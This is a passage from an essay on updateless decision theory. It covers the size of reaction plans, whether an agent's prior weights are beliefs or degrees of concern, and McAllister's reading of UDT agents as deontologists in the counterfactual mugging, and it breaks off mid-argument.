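Schoppers (1989), in *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches*, described universal plans as caches that store reactions to classes of situations. Caching takes up space but reduces the average time needed to choose a response. Schoppers thought Ginsberg was arguing from one extreme of this trade-off, and defended using more space without going to the other extreme. Ginsberg (1989), in *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers*, distinguished plans that specify an action for every situation from plans that cover only some situations, mainly to store the results of earlier planning. Ginsberg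 did not object to preparing for likely contingencies.

Schoppers (1994), in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size*, criticized the count for treating the sensor inputs as independent. A world of *N* blocks has roughly *N*^*N* states, but Schoppers found that actual universal plans for it grow only in proportion to *N*^3. For nine blocks, *N*^*N* is about 387 million and *N*^3 is 729, before any constant factor. The plans are smaller because they use variables, which let one rule about moving whatever block is in the way replace a separate rule for each block.

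In *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, Peter Jonsson and Christer Bäckström later showed that such savings have limits. For some planning problems, no universal plan can be both small and fast and still always reach the goal when the goal is reachable. "Small" and "fast" mean that the plan's size and running time grow no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The proof assumes, as most computer scientists believe, that the polynomial hierarchy, a series of increasingly broad classes of computational problems, doesn't collapse.

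A universal plan is easy to build if it doesn't have to be both small and fast. If it can be very large, a builder can store the right action for every state in a decision tree, where the agent can find it quickly. If it can be slow, the agent can run a planner each time it has to act and carry out only the first step of the shortest plan. That program is small however many states there are. A complete universal plan can therefore be implemented as either an exponentially large table or a short program that calculates each entry.

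Jonsson and Bäckström also found a problem with calculating entries on demand. Suppose the goal is to switch on a lamp, but the planner's plan is always to toggle an irrelevant fan first and then switch on the lamp. This plan works if the agent completes it, but an agent that plans again after every step will switch the fan on and off forever. Requiring the shortest plan prevents this, since the agent then switches on the lamp immediately. As with Dai's copies, calculations that each look reasonable alone can produce rows that don't work together.

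### Does it matter that nobody could build the table?

These results rebut the claim that updateless agents with rich senses must work by retrieval. Such an agent couldn't store the full table, and its builder couldn't search all the policies. The agent would have to exploit the structure of its problems or calculate entries when it needs them. Observations that nobody planned for increase this need, though they also raise separate difficulties.

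But size is a poor reason for rejecting the charge in general. The policy for the mugging has only two rows. If only size kept UDT agents from being lookup tables, an agent that only played Omega's game would be one, and it might stop being one when somebody gave it more sensors. A critic can also grant that nobody will ever build the table and still maintain that it captures everything that matters about how the agent decides.

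Nesov's reply is better because it works for small tables too. If UDT defines which output is best, the formula gives no reason to think that an agent following it retrieves anything. This also weakens the critic's contrast between updating agents, which use an observation to change their probabilities, and UDT1.1, which uses it only to find a row. An updateless agent that calculates its tails row on demand uses the observation to choose which row to calculate, and therefore which worlds to include in the sum. An updating agent also uses the observation to select worlds, but selects fewer.

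The drawback of this defense is that a machine containing only the finished table satisfies the definition just as well as an agent that works out each answer. UDT defines the best output but not how to produce it, so someone who thinks these are different agents needs a reason from outside UDT.

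## Reading the agent as caring about every possible world

A stored table and a full calculation can both hand Omega the $100, but anyone tempted to follow UDT in person will also want to know why an agent would do it. A builder who will receive the agent's earnings has an obvious reason to want it to pay, but the agent itself pays when it knows that paying will only cost it money. In *UDT agents as deontologists*, McAllister offered three readings of what the agent might be thinking, none of which changes the algorithm. On two of them the agent cares about worlds other than the one where it loses the $100. (On the third, it pays because paying is right.)

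### One actual world or many

The agent might regard all possible worlds as equally real and see itself as acting in all of them at once. Its decision to pay costs $100 in the tails world and earns $10,000 in the heads world. One world matters more to it than another only because the agent's builder gave that world more weight. McAllister thought that Dai held roughly this view, but wasn't sure.

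Or the agent might believe that one world is actual and the others are only possible. Once the coin has come up tails, it knows that the heads world isn't actual. But it still cares about the heads world as much as before, and it is glad that Omega gave it $10,000 there.

A possible world here is a whole history that the universe might have, for all the agent knew at the start. If the universe splits into parallel branches, as some physicists believe, all the branches together make up one possible world. So someone can believe in parallel branches without believing that all possible worlds are real.

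A commenter under McAllister's post couldn't see how the two agents differ. The second one seems to label one of its worlds "actual" and then ignore the label. If it doesn't care which world is actual, why would it spend any effort finding out?

The formula for a policy's value supports the commenter, because it doesn't depend on which world is actual. Suppose the agent also keeps a list of its current beliefs about which world is actual, with 0.5 for each side of the coin before the toss, then 0 for heads and 1 for tails once it sees tails. The agent would still pay if someone deleted this list or swapped its entries.

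The agent can find the right row of its policy from its observation alone, without the label. In the umbrella example, a forecast of rain is compatible with two worlds, and the agent decides to carry the umbrella without settling which is actual. It doesn't need the label to answer questions correctly either. If somebody rewards it for naming the side the coin landed on, the policy with the highest value is to say "tails" after seeing tails.

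So the label makes no difference to what a UDT agent does, but it can matter to a person wondering whether to become one. If they think only one world is actual, they can ask whether it makes sense to go on caring about the others, and stop paying if it doesn't. Someone who thinks the heads world is just as real can't dismiss the $10,000 as money nobody ever received, but that belief is a very large claim about what exists.

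Another commenter objected that a decision algorithm can only care about things it has access to, and that the actual world isn't one of them. McAllister replied that an agent is a physical implementation of an algorithm, and that not every algorithm gets run. On that view, "actual" marks a real difference between worlds, even if the agent's calculation doesn't use it. McAllister also treated the question of what exists as separate from the decision theory, so the two didn't disagree about how UDT works.

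### The prior as a measure of concern

Whichever of these views the agent takes, the 0.5 it uses for heads can't be its present belief that the coin landed heads, because it has seen tails. Dai had already asked what such numbers might be in *What Are Probabilities, Anyway?* (2009), where he went through four answers:

| Which worlds are real | What the weights represent |
|---|---|
| Only one | Beliefs about which world is real |
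| All of them | Beliefs about which world I am in |
| All, but to different degrees | How real each world is |
| All of them | How much I care about each world |

Dai thought all four involved an arbitrary choice. An agent's starting weights should express complete ignorance, but any particular set of weights contains some information. One well-known proposal treats the history of the world as the output of a universal Turing machine, an idealized computer that can run any program, when it receives random input. This favors worlds that a short program can generate. But there are many universal Turing machines, and a program that is short on one can be long on another, so somebody has to choose the machine. Dai didn't think evolution could make the choice for us. If our genes contain a useful prior, that is because evolution works roughly like updating, which would have needed a prior of its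 own.

He leaned toward the last answer because it leaves the most room for arbitrariness, since people are allowed to have arbitrary values. He also admitted that it might just add another hard problem to the unsolved ones about values. The answer appeals for UDT because if 0.5 measures how much the agent cares about the heads world, seeing tails doesn't show that the number was wrong.

In *relevance of the real measure*, a message to a mailing list, Dai (2001) had already imagined two deterministic universes, A with a measure of 0.9 and B with 0.1. Their histories are the same until an experiment has different results in A and B. Before the experiment, you can bet $10 at even odds on A's result. The standard answer is to take the bet, because weighting the outcomes by measure makes it worth 0.9 × $10 − 0.1 × $10 = $8. But if measure and concern are separate, a person who cares more than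 nine times as much about B as about A should refuse.

Scott Garrabrant went further in a dialogue posted in February 2014 and dropped the notion of existence altogether. One character hears about creatures that have evolved in a simulated universe and may be about to destroy themselves. The character hopes they survive, and keeps hoping after learning that nobody will see the result, and even that nobody ever ran the simulation. The hope weakens only when the character learns that the rules of the creatures' universe take millions of bits to describe. The character cares more about simpler worlds, and therefore makes the same decisions as someone who believes that simple worlds are more likely to exist. The other speaker asks whether this leaves any room for expecting to see simple things. The first character answers that its actions matter more to it in the cases where it sees simple things,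 so it prepares for those cases, and it doesn't see how that differs from expecting them.

One reader thought it made little sense to care less about people because they live under uglier physics. Dai answered that a person could care about everyone equally and still favor simple worlds. If every endless string of zeros and ones is an input to a universal machine, and all the strings get equal weight, then a 10-bit program begins one string in 1,024 and a 20-bit program begins one in 1,048,576. In a sense, then, there are more copies of the people in the simpler world, which has the shorter program. Garrabrant used the same justification but wouldn't speak of "more copies", because in Garrabrant's view the only measure of worlds is the one a person assigns.

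If these weights only express concern, a person might simply choose pleasant ones. A reader of Dai's 2009 post suggested a "wishful thinking" prior, concentrated on worlds where everything turns out well. Dai replied that choosing the initial weights is a job for moral philosophy, like choosing a utility function, but that the right decisions then follow from the weights a person really has. He compared switching to more convenient weights to rewriting your utility function so that everything has infinite utility. He also asked whether the reader, if convinced that all possible worlds are real, would put all their money into lottery tickets. If not, he argued, the reader already cares more about simple worlds. The reader conceded that this was a good point.

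Dai's reply explains why most people wouldn't switch, but it offers no argument against someone who really does care most about the worlds in which their ticket wins. That person is mistaken about how the world works if the weights are beliefs, but if they are degrees of concern, the person just has strange values, which a long run of losing tickets needn't change. Dai didn't claim to know the right weights. In a comment on Benya's (2014) reply to Garrabrant, *I like simplicity, but not THAT much*, he said that some other distribution of care seemed just as plausible as the one that favors short programs. He thought progress would first require a better account of what it means for people to have particular values, since we aren't agents with built-in utility functions.

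### Why choices cannot separate belief from concern

Nobody can find out by watching the agent whether its weights are beliefs or degrees of concern, and a little algebra shows why. Number the worlds, and write *p_i* for the weight of world *i* and *u_i* for the utility the agent gets there under a given policy. The policy's value is

*V* = Σ *p_i* × *u_i*.

Now pick any positive number *c_i* for each world. Multiply each weight by its *c_i*, and divide the results by their total, *C* = Σ *p_i* × *c_i*, so that they add up to one again. Then divide every utility in world *i* by *c_i*. The new value is

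*V′* = Σ (*p_i* × *c_i* / *C*) × (*u_i* / *c_i*) = *V* / *C*.

The *c_i* cancel, leaving the old value divided by a constant that is the same for every policy. The agent therefore ranks the policies in the same order and makes the same choices.

In the mugging, suppose *c* = 1 for heads and *c* = 3 for tails. The weights change from 1/2 each to 1/4 for heads and 3/4 for tails. The $10,000 still counts as 10,000, but the $100 loss counts as 33.33. Paying is therefore worth 2,500 − 25 = 2,475, half the original 4,950. The last row of the table uses a more extreme pair of numbers.

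| *c* for heads and tails | Weights | Utility of paying, heads and tails | Value of paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 10,000 and −100 | 4,950 |
| 1 and 3 | 0.25 and 0.75 | 10,000 and −33.33 | 2,475 |
| 1 and 99 | 0.01 and 0.99 | 10,000 and −1.01 | 99 |

Refusing is worth nothing in every row, so the agent always pays. An observer could describe it as thinking that heads and tails are equally likely and valuing a dollar the same in either case, or as being 99% sure of tails but almost indifferent to losing money if the coin lands that way.

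However large the second number gets, the weight on heads never reaches zero. An updating agent that has seen tails gives heads a weight of exactly zero, so no amount of utility on heads can make it pay. Rescaling can therefore move numbers between belief and concern, but it can't turn an updateless agent into an updating one. The table also doesn't include the agent who knows that the coin landed tails and pays anyway out of concern for the heads world. That agent's belief in heads is zero, so the weight it uses in its calculation has to be something other than that belief.

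Economists and statisticians have studied this problem as state-dependent utility, where the same outcome can be worth more in one state of the world than in another. *State-Dependent Utilities* points out that if one pair of probabilities and utilities fits an agent's preferences, so do many other pairs, provided their probabilities assign zero to the same events. A theorist can get a unique probability by choosing which outcomes count as constant across states, but a different choice can produce a different probability. In the mugging, the weights are 1/2 on heads and 1/2 on tails if losing $100 is equally bad in both cases, but 1/4 on heads and 3/4 on tails if the loss is a third as bad on tails.

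More information about the agent can break the tie. Schmeidler, Karni and Vind (1983), in *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities*, derived probabilities and utilities together by also using the preferences the agent would have if the states had some hypothetical probabilities. Suppose we ask the agents in the first two rows of the table, who make all the same choices in the real game, to imagine that heads and tails each have a probability of one half. The first would value a dollar on heads as much as a dollar on tails, but the second would want three dollars on tails to match one on heads.

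*On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000) points out that this method doesn't guarantee a unique result, because the theorist's choice of hypothetical probabilities is arbitrary. The paper also develops a different set of axioms, originally due to Karni and Schmeidler, that does guarantee one. The method has a further problem with an agent like Garrabrant's character. It requires the agent to change its probabilities while keeping its values fixed, which is impossible for an agent whose probabilities are nothing but degrees of concern.

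The readings may still describe different states of mind. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that two representations can determine the same preferences without being psychologically equivalent. A person who is nearly certain of tails and a person who thinks the coin could have gone either way may well differ in what they expect and what surprises them. But evidence of such a difference would have to come from something other than their choices in Omega's game.

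### Updating agents have the same freedom

The algebra doesn't depend on whether the weights come from before or after an observation, so it works for updating agents as well. For example, the updating agent that has heard a forecast of rain gives rain a probability of 0.75, and assigns an expected utility of 5 to carrying the umbrella and 2 to leaving it. With *c* = 1 for rain and *c* = 3 for dry weather, the two kinds of weather get equal weights and utilities on dry days shrink to a third. The options are then worth 3.33 and 1.33, so the agent still carries the umbrella. An observer could describe it as thinking rain and dry weather equally likely, and as caring less about what happens on dry days.

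In *Probabilities are not the right concept*, which builds on work by Dai, Garrabrant and others, David Matolcsi finds the same entanglement in ordinary bets. Suppose you can choose between a dollar if there is no hyperinflation in the next ten years and ten dollars if there is. Your choice is little evidence of how likely you think hyperinflation is, because ten dollars would buy hardly anything if it happened.

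Matolcsi's other example is Sleeping Beauty, a puzzle in which researchers wake a sleeper once if a fair coin lands heads and twice if it lands tails, and make her forget each waking. Each time she wakes, she can choose either a piece of chocolate if the coin landed heads, or a piece with probability *p* from a random number generator. If we define her probability of heads as the *p* at which she is indifferent, that probability depends on how she values forgotten chocolate, even though her evidence about the coin stays the same. If two forgotten pieces are worth twice as much to her as one, *p* is 1/3. If they are worth no more than one, *p* is about 0.382.

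Matolcsi tried to remove the problem by betting on something whose value wouldn't depend on the outcome, such as the appearance of a happy planet too far away for anything on Earth to affect. That works for questions like hyperinflation, but not for questions like whether we live in a simulation, because it isn't clear whether the planet would appear inside the simulation or outside it.

So an observer can also treat an updating agent's probabilities as degrees of concern, but this reading seems more natural for UDT. Under this reading, an updating agent stops caring about the heads world the moment it sees tails, which would be odd for a value but is ordinary for a belief. An updateless agent's weights stay fixed whatever it sees, as we would expect of values.

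### Two kinds of probability

McAllister had written that a UDT agent cares about possible worlds according to how probable they seemed to its builders. Nesov objected that this left out the probabilities supplied by the mathematical intuition, which depend on the agent's own decision. They misunderstood each other at first, partly because Dai had used the letter *P* both for the programs that represent worlds and for the probabilities of how those programs would run. They eventually agreed that UDT can contain two separate sets of numbers, and McAllister added a footnote limiting the claims of *UDT agents as deontologists*.

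In the formula from McAllister's write-up, *EU(f)* = Σ *M(f, E)* × *U(E)*, the weights on worlds don't appear separately. They are inside the utility function, and only if it has the form

*U(E)* = Σ *p_i* × *u_i(E_i)*,

where *E_i* is the part of the history *E* that takes place in world *i*. The numbers *p_i* are fixed when the builder writes the agent. The numbers *M(f, E)* change with the policy *f* that the agent is considering.

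Suppose Omega predicts correctly only 90% of the time. Heads and tails each have a weight of 0.5 whatever the agent does. But on heads, *M* gives a probability of 0.9 to receiving the $10,000 if the policy is to pay, and 0.1 if the policy is to refuse. Paying is worth 0.5 × 0.9 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,450, and refusing is worth 0.5 × 0.1 × $10,000 = $500. The agent can treat the 0.5 as a measure of how much it cares about the heads world, but it can't treat the 0.9 and the 0.1 the same way unless its concern for a history changes with the policy it is evaluating. This also limits wishful thinking, because how much the agent cares about the worlds that contain Omega doesn't determine what Omega does in them.

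McAllister's other concession was that some UDT agents have no weights on worlds at all. *Towards a New Decision Theory* allows a utility function defined over all the worlds together, and derives a probability distribution over worlds only when the agent's preferences about each world are independent of what happens in the others. In an example Dai gave later, one box contains an apple, another contains an orange, and both are free. A third box costs a penny and contains one of the two fruits, already chosen by a coin toss. Under ordinary expected utility, if the agent cares only about the fruit and the penny, the third box can't be the best choice, because a mixture of two prizes is never better than the better of the two. But a UDT agent can prefer to have an apple in one world and an orange in the other, and pay the penny to get that.

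No choice of weights can represent this agent if it prefers different fruit in the two worlds, regardless of which world gets the apple. Ignoring the penny, we can assign a utility of 10 to different fruit in the two worlds and 0 to the same fruit in both. If utility were a sum of separate amounts for each world, "apple, orange" and "orange, apple" together would have to be worth as much as "apple, apple" and "orange, orange" together, because each pair contains one apple and one orange in each world. But the first two add up to 20 and the last two to 0. This holds even if an apple's value differs between worlds. So there is no answer to how much this agent cares about either world. We can still picture it as acting in all worlds at once. It is harder to picture it as believing that only one world is actual, since it would then be paying a penny to make its real fruit different from a fruit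 that doesn't exist.

The distinction also bears on another commenter's complaint that UDT considers worlds in which some remote digit of pi is 1, worlds in which it is 2, and so on, even after the agent knows the digit. All but one of these are contradictions, and it is hard to believe that they are as real as our own world, or to be glad about what happens in them. Nesov's account offers a partial answer. In UDT, he said, different programs represent uncertainty about what the agent will observe and where it is, while different histories of one program represent uncertainty about what follows from that program. Uncertainty about a digit of pi is of the second kind. There is only one world, and *M* assigns probabilities to the ways it might turn out to run, so the agent has no impossible worlds to care about. But suppose Omega uses a digit of pi instead of a coin, and the agent has already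 worked out that the digit is the one on which it has to pay. The agent refuses if *M* now gives the other digits a probability of zero, but if *M* keeps the old probabilities, it pays for the sake of an outcome it can prove to be impossible. Dai's proposal doesn't specify which a UDT agent should do.

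## Reading the agent as doing what is right

On McAllister's third reading, which we can call the rightness reading, the agent cares only about the actual world, not about worlds it knows to be impossible. All it cares about in the actual world is whether its present act maximizes a fixed act-evaluating function, which its builder installed to score its possible acts. For a UDT agent, this function is the updateless formula with the builder's prior and utilities filled in. McAllister called such an agent "the ultimate deontologist" because it doesn't care what its act leads to.

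When Omega asks for the $100, the agent still puts 0.5 on heads in its calculation. On this reading, the 0.5 is part of the definition of a right act, just as 9/5 is part of the rule for converting Celsius to Fahrenheit. It is not a belief or a degree of concern. Paying scores 4,950 and refusing scores zero, so paying is right. The agent pays and is content because it did the right thing.

The calculation considers what would have happened on heads, but McAllister denied that this commits the agent to the existence of a heads world. This helps theories whose suppositions are stranger than a coin landing the other way. Functional decision theory, a relative of UDT that Yudkowsky and Nate Soares developed, asks what would happen if a mathematical function had a different output from its actual one. Schwarz points out in *On Functional Decision Theory* that this means supposing a mathematical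 falsehood, and that Yudkowsky and Soares don't explain how to calculate what would follow from it. He asks why the agent shouldn't suppose instead that it is the kind of agent who chooses the other act, which is at least possible. On the rightness reading, an agent can run either calculation without believing in the world it describes. But the two might score acts differently, so the builder's choice between them could change which acts are right.

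### The builder and the agent

The builder, who will receive the agent's earnings, installs a function that ranks paying highest. If the coin then lands tails, the builder loses $100 and may well wish the agent had refused, though the agent has lost nothing it cares about.

A participant in another LessWrong discussion drew a similar distinction, saying that the programmer and the agent make decisions at different times, with different goals and knowledge. Somebody else had asked where to draw the line, since a programmer ultimately makes every decision that an agent makes. McAllister would answer that the two have different reasons, because the programmer gave the agent this function in the hope of earning money, while the agent pays because it wants to do what is right.

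McAllister admitted that asking what the agent could be thinking meant treating it as if it were human, but thought the question worthwhile for people who want to use UDT to work out what they themselves should do.

This reading doesn't change the formalism. McAllister changed the post's title from "UDT agents are deontologists" to "UDT agents as deontologists" to make this clear. He compared the reading to Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance", in which we describe a thing as having beliefs and desires in order to make sense of what it does. He didn't claim that the reading helps anyone understand UDT as a decision theory, and he told Nesov that the post wasn't for readers who only wanted an agent to go out and collect utility for them.

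### The True Counterfactual Mugging

McAllister then argued that nobody can really mug a UDT agent. He borrowed from Yudkowsky's "true" version of the Prisoner's Dilemma, in which each of two players does better by betraying the other, but both do worse if both betray than if neither does. Yudkowsky had replaced the usual years in prison with stakes that visibly included everything the player cared about. In a True Counterfactual Mugging, Omega would likewise ask for utility itself instead of dollars.

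Omega cannot make an agent that wants only to act rightly give up anything it values. Suppose Omega requests some act, and the act-evaluating function takes the whole offer into account. If the requested act scores highest, performing it is right. If another act scores higher, the agent performs that one instead and again acts rightly. Either way, it gets all the utility it could have had. McAllister stressed that the agent gets this utility in the actual world, not just in expectation.

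The argument needs two qualifications. McAllister's claim that the agent lives in the best of all possible worlds "no matter what it does" is true only if the agent calculates correctly. An agent that makes a mistake and keeps the $100 has done the wrong thing by its own standard. The function must also have a maximum, and it has none in the case of the button that pays more the longer the agent waits. An agent that pressed that button on day 100 would earn $99 for its builder and nothing for itself.

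One commenter asked whether the True Counterfactual Mugging trivially defines the correct decision, and what its point was. The complaint is fair. The original puzzle was hard because the agent seemed to want money and gave it away. McAllister removes that conflict only by changing what counts as the agent's utility, so that the agent doesn't want money. His argument gives no reason to build or become such an agent. It would apply equally well to an agent built to refuse Omega, since that agent would be satisfied with refusing.

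This reading also doesn't carry over easily to people, who care about money as well as about acting rightly. Suppose someone accepts UDT's standard of rightness, and acting rightly is worth $5,000 to them. If they pay Omega the $100, they come out $4,900 ahead by their own values, even though the coin landed tails. In this case, McAllister's remark that the agent "really gained" is true of a person. But suppose both sums were 10,000 times larger, so that Omega asks for $1 million on tails and would have given $100 million on heads. If a dollar still counts as one unit of utility, UDT still recommends paying, but the person would lose $995,000 on balance and so refuses. In a later LessWrong discussion, one participant described a version in which you lose a hand on tails and Omega would have saved your life on heads, and expected that you would be very tempted to keep the hand. To follow UDT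 at any stakes, a person would have to care more about acting rightly than about anything Omega could ask for.

Another commenter objected that McAllister was adding human emotions to a decision procedure. They imagined an agent that always takes the first option anyone presents to it but reacts to the outcome as a human would. In Newcomb's Problem, a predictor has put $1 million in a closed box only if it expected the agent to leave behind a second box containing $1,000. This agent takes one box or two depending on which option someone presents first, and it is happy if it gets the million, so what makes an agent choose can be separate from what makes it happy.

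McAllister liked the example. He asked the commenter to imagine wanting someone they cared about, who was choosing in this way, to choose differently. It could then be useful to have some idea of what the choices feel like from inside. That may be so, but it doesn't answer the objection. A builder could give a UDT agent a part that produces regret whenever the agent loses money, and the agent would go on paying Omega and regretting it. The algorithm leaves open whether the agent is happy. It supports only the weaker claim that the agent makes the choices we would expect from somebody who wanted only to maximize this function.

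### Does "deontologist" fit?

*Deontology for Consequentialists*, a LessWrong post from the same year as McAllister's, gives the basic assumption of consequentialism as "The rightness of something depends on what happens subsequently." By this test, a UDT agent isn't a consequentialist about its own acts. When it pays on tails, everything that happens afterwards is bad or neutral. Paying is right because of a prize in a world where the coin landed heads.

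But the function that makes paying right adds up consequences, weighted by probability. One commenter summarized McAllister's view as saying that the agent follows rules from its programmer which don't explicitly use the desirability of any consequence, and McAllister thought this was about right. The summary is true of a machine that contains only the finished table, but a full UDT agent multiplies the desirability of consequences by their probabilities every time it runs. A defender of the rightness reading can only add that the builder is the one who desires those consequences.

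Someone can weigh outcomes by probability and still be a deontologist. In *Duty and Doubt*, Lazar suggests that deontologists have been slow to discuss risk because standard decision theory looks superficially like consequentialist reasoning, and argues that its central tenets shouldn't put them off. Someone who thinks that promises bind regardless of the consequences can still be unsure whether they made one, and need a way to take that chance into account. So the form of the calculation matters less than what it counts, which in the mugging is dollars.

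Another commenter suggested that philosophers already had a name for what McAllister was describing: rule-utilitarianism. Rule consequentialism, the more general view, holds that an act is right if it follows the rules whose general acceptance would have the best consequences. Like UDT, it uses consequences to choose a rule and then uses the rule to judge the act. In 1956, J. J. C. Smart accused its followers of "rule worship" because they keep to a rule even when they can see that breaking it would do more good. An updating agent could make the same complaint about anyone who pays Omega on tails.

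Another standard objection to rule consequentialism is that it collapses into judging each act by its own consequences. If rules can be as detailed as we like, the best rule seems to be one with an exception for every case in which breaking it does more good. Rule consequentialists often reply that people couldn't learn or trust such complicated rules. This reply doesn't work for UDT, which allows policies of any complexity. Still, the collapse doesn't happen in the mugging, because the policy "pay, except when the coin has really landed tails" is the policy of refusing, and Omega predicts the refusal. It does happen in the umbrella example, where nobody is predicting the agent and the best policy is to do whatever has the best expected consequences given the forecast.

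A LessWrong discussion likens UDT to Kant's categorical imperative, under which you may act only in ways that you could will everyone to act. For example, you can't take out a car loan that you never intend to repay, because if everyone did so there would be no loans. A UDT agent also chooses for more than itself, but only for those whose behavior depends on the same calculation. If no lender could predict what it would do and no other borrower's decision depended on its own, a UDT agent that cared only about money would keep the car and stop paying.

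The commenter who mentioned rule-utilitarianism also proposed reversing McAllister's comparison to "All deontologists are UDT", because a builder can make a UDT agent whose function has nothing to do with rights, virtues or moral laws, and such an agent need not resemble a human deontologist. For a person who never lies, whatever the consequences, we can assign a utility of 1 to every history in which they never lie and 0 to all the others. If they can always avoid lying, never lying then has the highest possible expected utility under any prior. But we could do the same for anyone who sticks to any fixed policy, so we learn little about deontologists in particular from the reversal.

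McAllister rejected it for another reason. Describing deontologists as UDT agents would explain something familiar in terms of something obscure, and he wanted to do the reverse, using his familiarity with human deontologists to make sense of UDT agents. He could understand someone who acts on weird principles more easily than someone who thinks all possible worlds are equally actual, or who cares no more about the actual world than about the others.

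"Deontologist" therefore fits the agent's motive better than its standard of rightness. It fits best where the agent could do wrong once to avoid doing wrong more often. Suppose a fault will make the agent act wrongly ten times tomorrow, and Omega will repair it if the agent performs one act today that its function ranks below another. The agent refuses, because it cares only about the act it is performing now. Many deontologists likewise think that you shouldn't tell one lie to prevent ten. (If the function counts the losses from the fault, it may rank Omega's request highest, but then complying isn't wrong.)

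### Acting from duty

In the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785), Kant describes a shopkeeper who charges every customer the same fair price, including children who wouldn't notice being overcharged. He does it because honesty is good for business. Kant says he acts in accordance with duty but not from duty. Another shopkeeper might charge the same prices because it is the right thing to do, and nobody could tell from the price lists which shopkeeper was which.

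Defenders of UDT's relatives usually compare these agents to the first shopkeeper. One of them insists that such agents cooperate for what it gets them, not because they like cooperating. An agent that wants only paperclips cooperates when that gets it more paperclips. In this writer's example, a being called Omicron puts $1 million in one box and $1,000 in another, and tells the agent that it has already decided whether to fill the first. The agent takes both boxes, because nothing in the story makes their contents depend on its choice.

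McAllister's agent would also take both boxes, since its function ranks that highest, but it would act from duty, like the second shopkeeper. The rightness reading includes a claim about why the agent acts, as well as the claim that its acts match the function. The acts of a machine that contains only the finished table also match the function, as do those of an agent that cares about every possible world.

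We can often find out which motive a person has. If overcharging children became profitable, only the first shopkeeper would start doing it. We can't test a UDT agent this way, because its policy already covers every input it could receive, including news that circumstances have changed. Both descriptions of its motive have to fit the same complete table.

In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Michael Smith further distinguishes two kinds of people who want to do right. Some care directly about what makes an act right, such as honesty or the welfare of their friends. Others care about doing the right thing as such, whatever it turns out to be. Smith thinks good people are the first kind, and he calls the second attitude a fetish when it is someone's only moral motive.

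The rightness reading describes the second attitude. Paying is right because of the $10,000 on heads, but McAllister explicitly denies that the agent is happy about that money. An agent that cared about it would fit one of his other two readings. The timing also supports this, because the agent wants to do whichever of paying and refusing is right before it has finished calculating which one is. The agent differs from Smith's fetishist in one respect. A person who wants to do what is right can be persuaded that they were wrong about what rightness is, and will then act differently. McAllister says that for the agent, one particular computation "constitutes the essence of rightness", so the agent can be mistaken only about what that computation outputs.

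This creates a difficulty for the people McAllister wanted to help. The builder can justify counting this function as rightness, rather than another, by pointing to the expected $4,950, but the agent can't use that justification because it isn't supposed to care about earnings. A person who wants to follow UDT has no builder to justify the choice, and would have to find a justification elsewhere.

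### Loyalty to a past self

The Effective Altruism Forum post that reinterprets such theories as commitment puts your past self in the role of the builder. In its opening blackmail example, Omega knows something embarrassing about you and threatens to publish it unless you pay $100. Making the threat costs Omega a little, and Omega wouldn't have made it without predicting that you would pay. Everyone agrees that you should bind yourself in advance not to pay, if you can. The post proposes handling all such cases at once through "the great commitment", which means committing now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to.

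The post also applies the idea to Parfit's Hitchhiker. You are dying of thirst in a desert, and Omega will drive you to the city only if it predicts that you will pay $1,000 once you arrive. At the cash machine, you would gain by walking away, but you pay because your earlier self would have committed you to paying. According to the post, this approach gives the same recommendations as functional decision theory without calling them rational. The post limits decision theory to the question of which choices are rational and leaves the question of how we should force our future selves to be irrational to a separate "commitment theory".

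The difference in motive is clearest in the post's version of a case by the philosopher Will MacAskill. You must take one of two transparent boxes. The right box contains a glitter bomb that will take you hours to clean up. Omega put a real bomb in the left box unless it predicted that you would take that box even if you saw a bomb in it, in which case Omega left it empty. Omega's predictions are wrong once in a trillion trillion times, and you see a bomb in the left box.

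Let *c* be how bad the cleaning is, *D* how bad it is to burn to death, and *ε* Omega's error rate of 10^−24. Committing to take the right box on seeing a bomb has an expected harm of (1 − *ε*) × *c*, since you escape the cleaning only if Omega errs and leaves the left box empty. Committing to the left box has an expected harm of *ε* × *D*. The left box is therefore the better commitment if death is less than about 10^24 times as bad as the cleaning. In that case, someone who sees a bomb and keeps the commitment takes the left box and dies.

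The post tells this from the point of view of a person who cries, reaches for the right box, and can't take it because that would betray their past self. McAllister's agent would have no reason to cry. It would take the left box and, until the explosion, have everything it wanted. The committed person still wants to live and knows what the commitment is costing them, so Omega's mistake really does take away something they value. As a picture of what a human being might think while following such a theory, this is more believable than McAllister's. (The post's author doesn't prefer the commitment framing and thinks it ultimately fails, because nobody can avoid the metaphysical questions it tries to set aside.)

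Commitment fits the counterfactual mugging less well than the hitchhiker. In Nesov's case you had no warning of the game, so you may never have committed yourself to paying. In the discussion that produced the example of the hand, its author noted that if you refuse Omega, you find that you weren't committed to paying. The other main participant replied that agents have a past, and that someone who has thought about decisions in general may already have settled on paying in cases like this. That reply helps people who had settled on paying, but not someone who first thinks about the matter when Omega is standing in front of them.

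Loyalty to a past self might still give that person a reason. Another LessWrong participant described identifying with "my immediately past self", who didn't yet know the result. The past self can't rewrite your brain, but you cooperate to some extent so that it doesn't have to waste more effort on binding you. On this view you have a reason to follow a plan you never formally made, although the participant wouldn't apply this reasoning to a fact as obvious as 1 + 1 = 2.

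Loyalty also raises the question of which past self you should be loyal to. *the best argument against deontology is about suitcases* criticizes a related view about a case where you can push people off a footbridge to save others, and everyone is hidden in a suitcase. Before anyone knows who is in which suitcase, a plan to push may improve everybody's prospects. On the "resolute" version of the view, you stick to that plan after you can see who is inside. The post objects that this makes the right act implausibly sensitive to the distant past, so that what you should do in 2020 may depend on your situation in 1990.

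The same thing can happen in Omega's game. Suppose that on Monday you think the coin is fair, and on Tuesday you learn that it lands heads only once in 200 tosses. On Wednesday it lands tails and Omega asks for the $100. The policy of paying is worth $4,950 by Monday's probabilities, but 0.005 × $10,000 − 0.995 × $100 = −$49.50 by Tuesday's. Neither past self knew how the coin would land, but Monday's would have committed you to paying and Tuesday's to refusing. You can follow the great commitment if you made it on Monday, but otherwise loyalty alone isn't enough to determine whether you should pay.

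## Why an updating agent can also be read as acting because it is right

McAllister offered the rightness reading to explain why an agent would pay Omega after losing the toss. The reading tells us less about updateless agents if it also fits other agents. In the discussion of *UDT agents as deontologists*, one commenter argued that it fits only updateless agents, and Nesov replied with a one-sentence counterexample.

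### The internal list

Nesov had complained that calling a decision "right" has no explanatory power and gives no guidance to anyone who wants to design a decision algorithm. The commenter thought it did explain something. With one unstated step filled in, the argument was:
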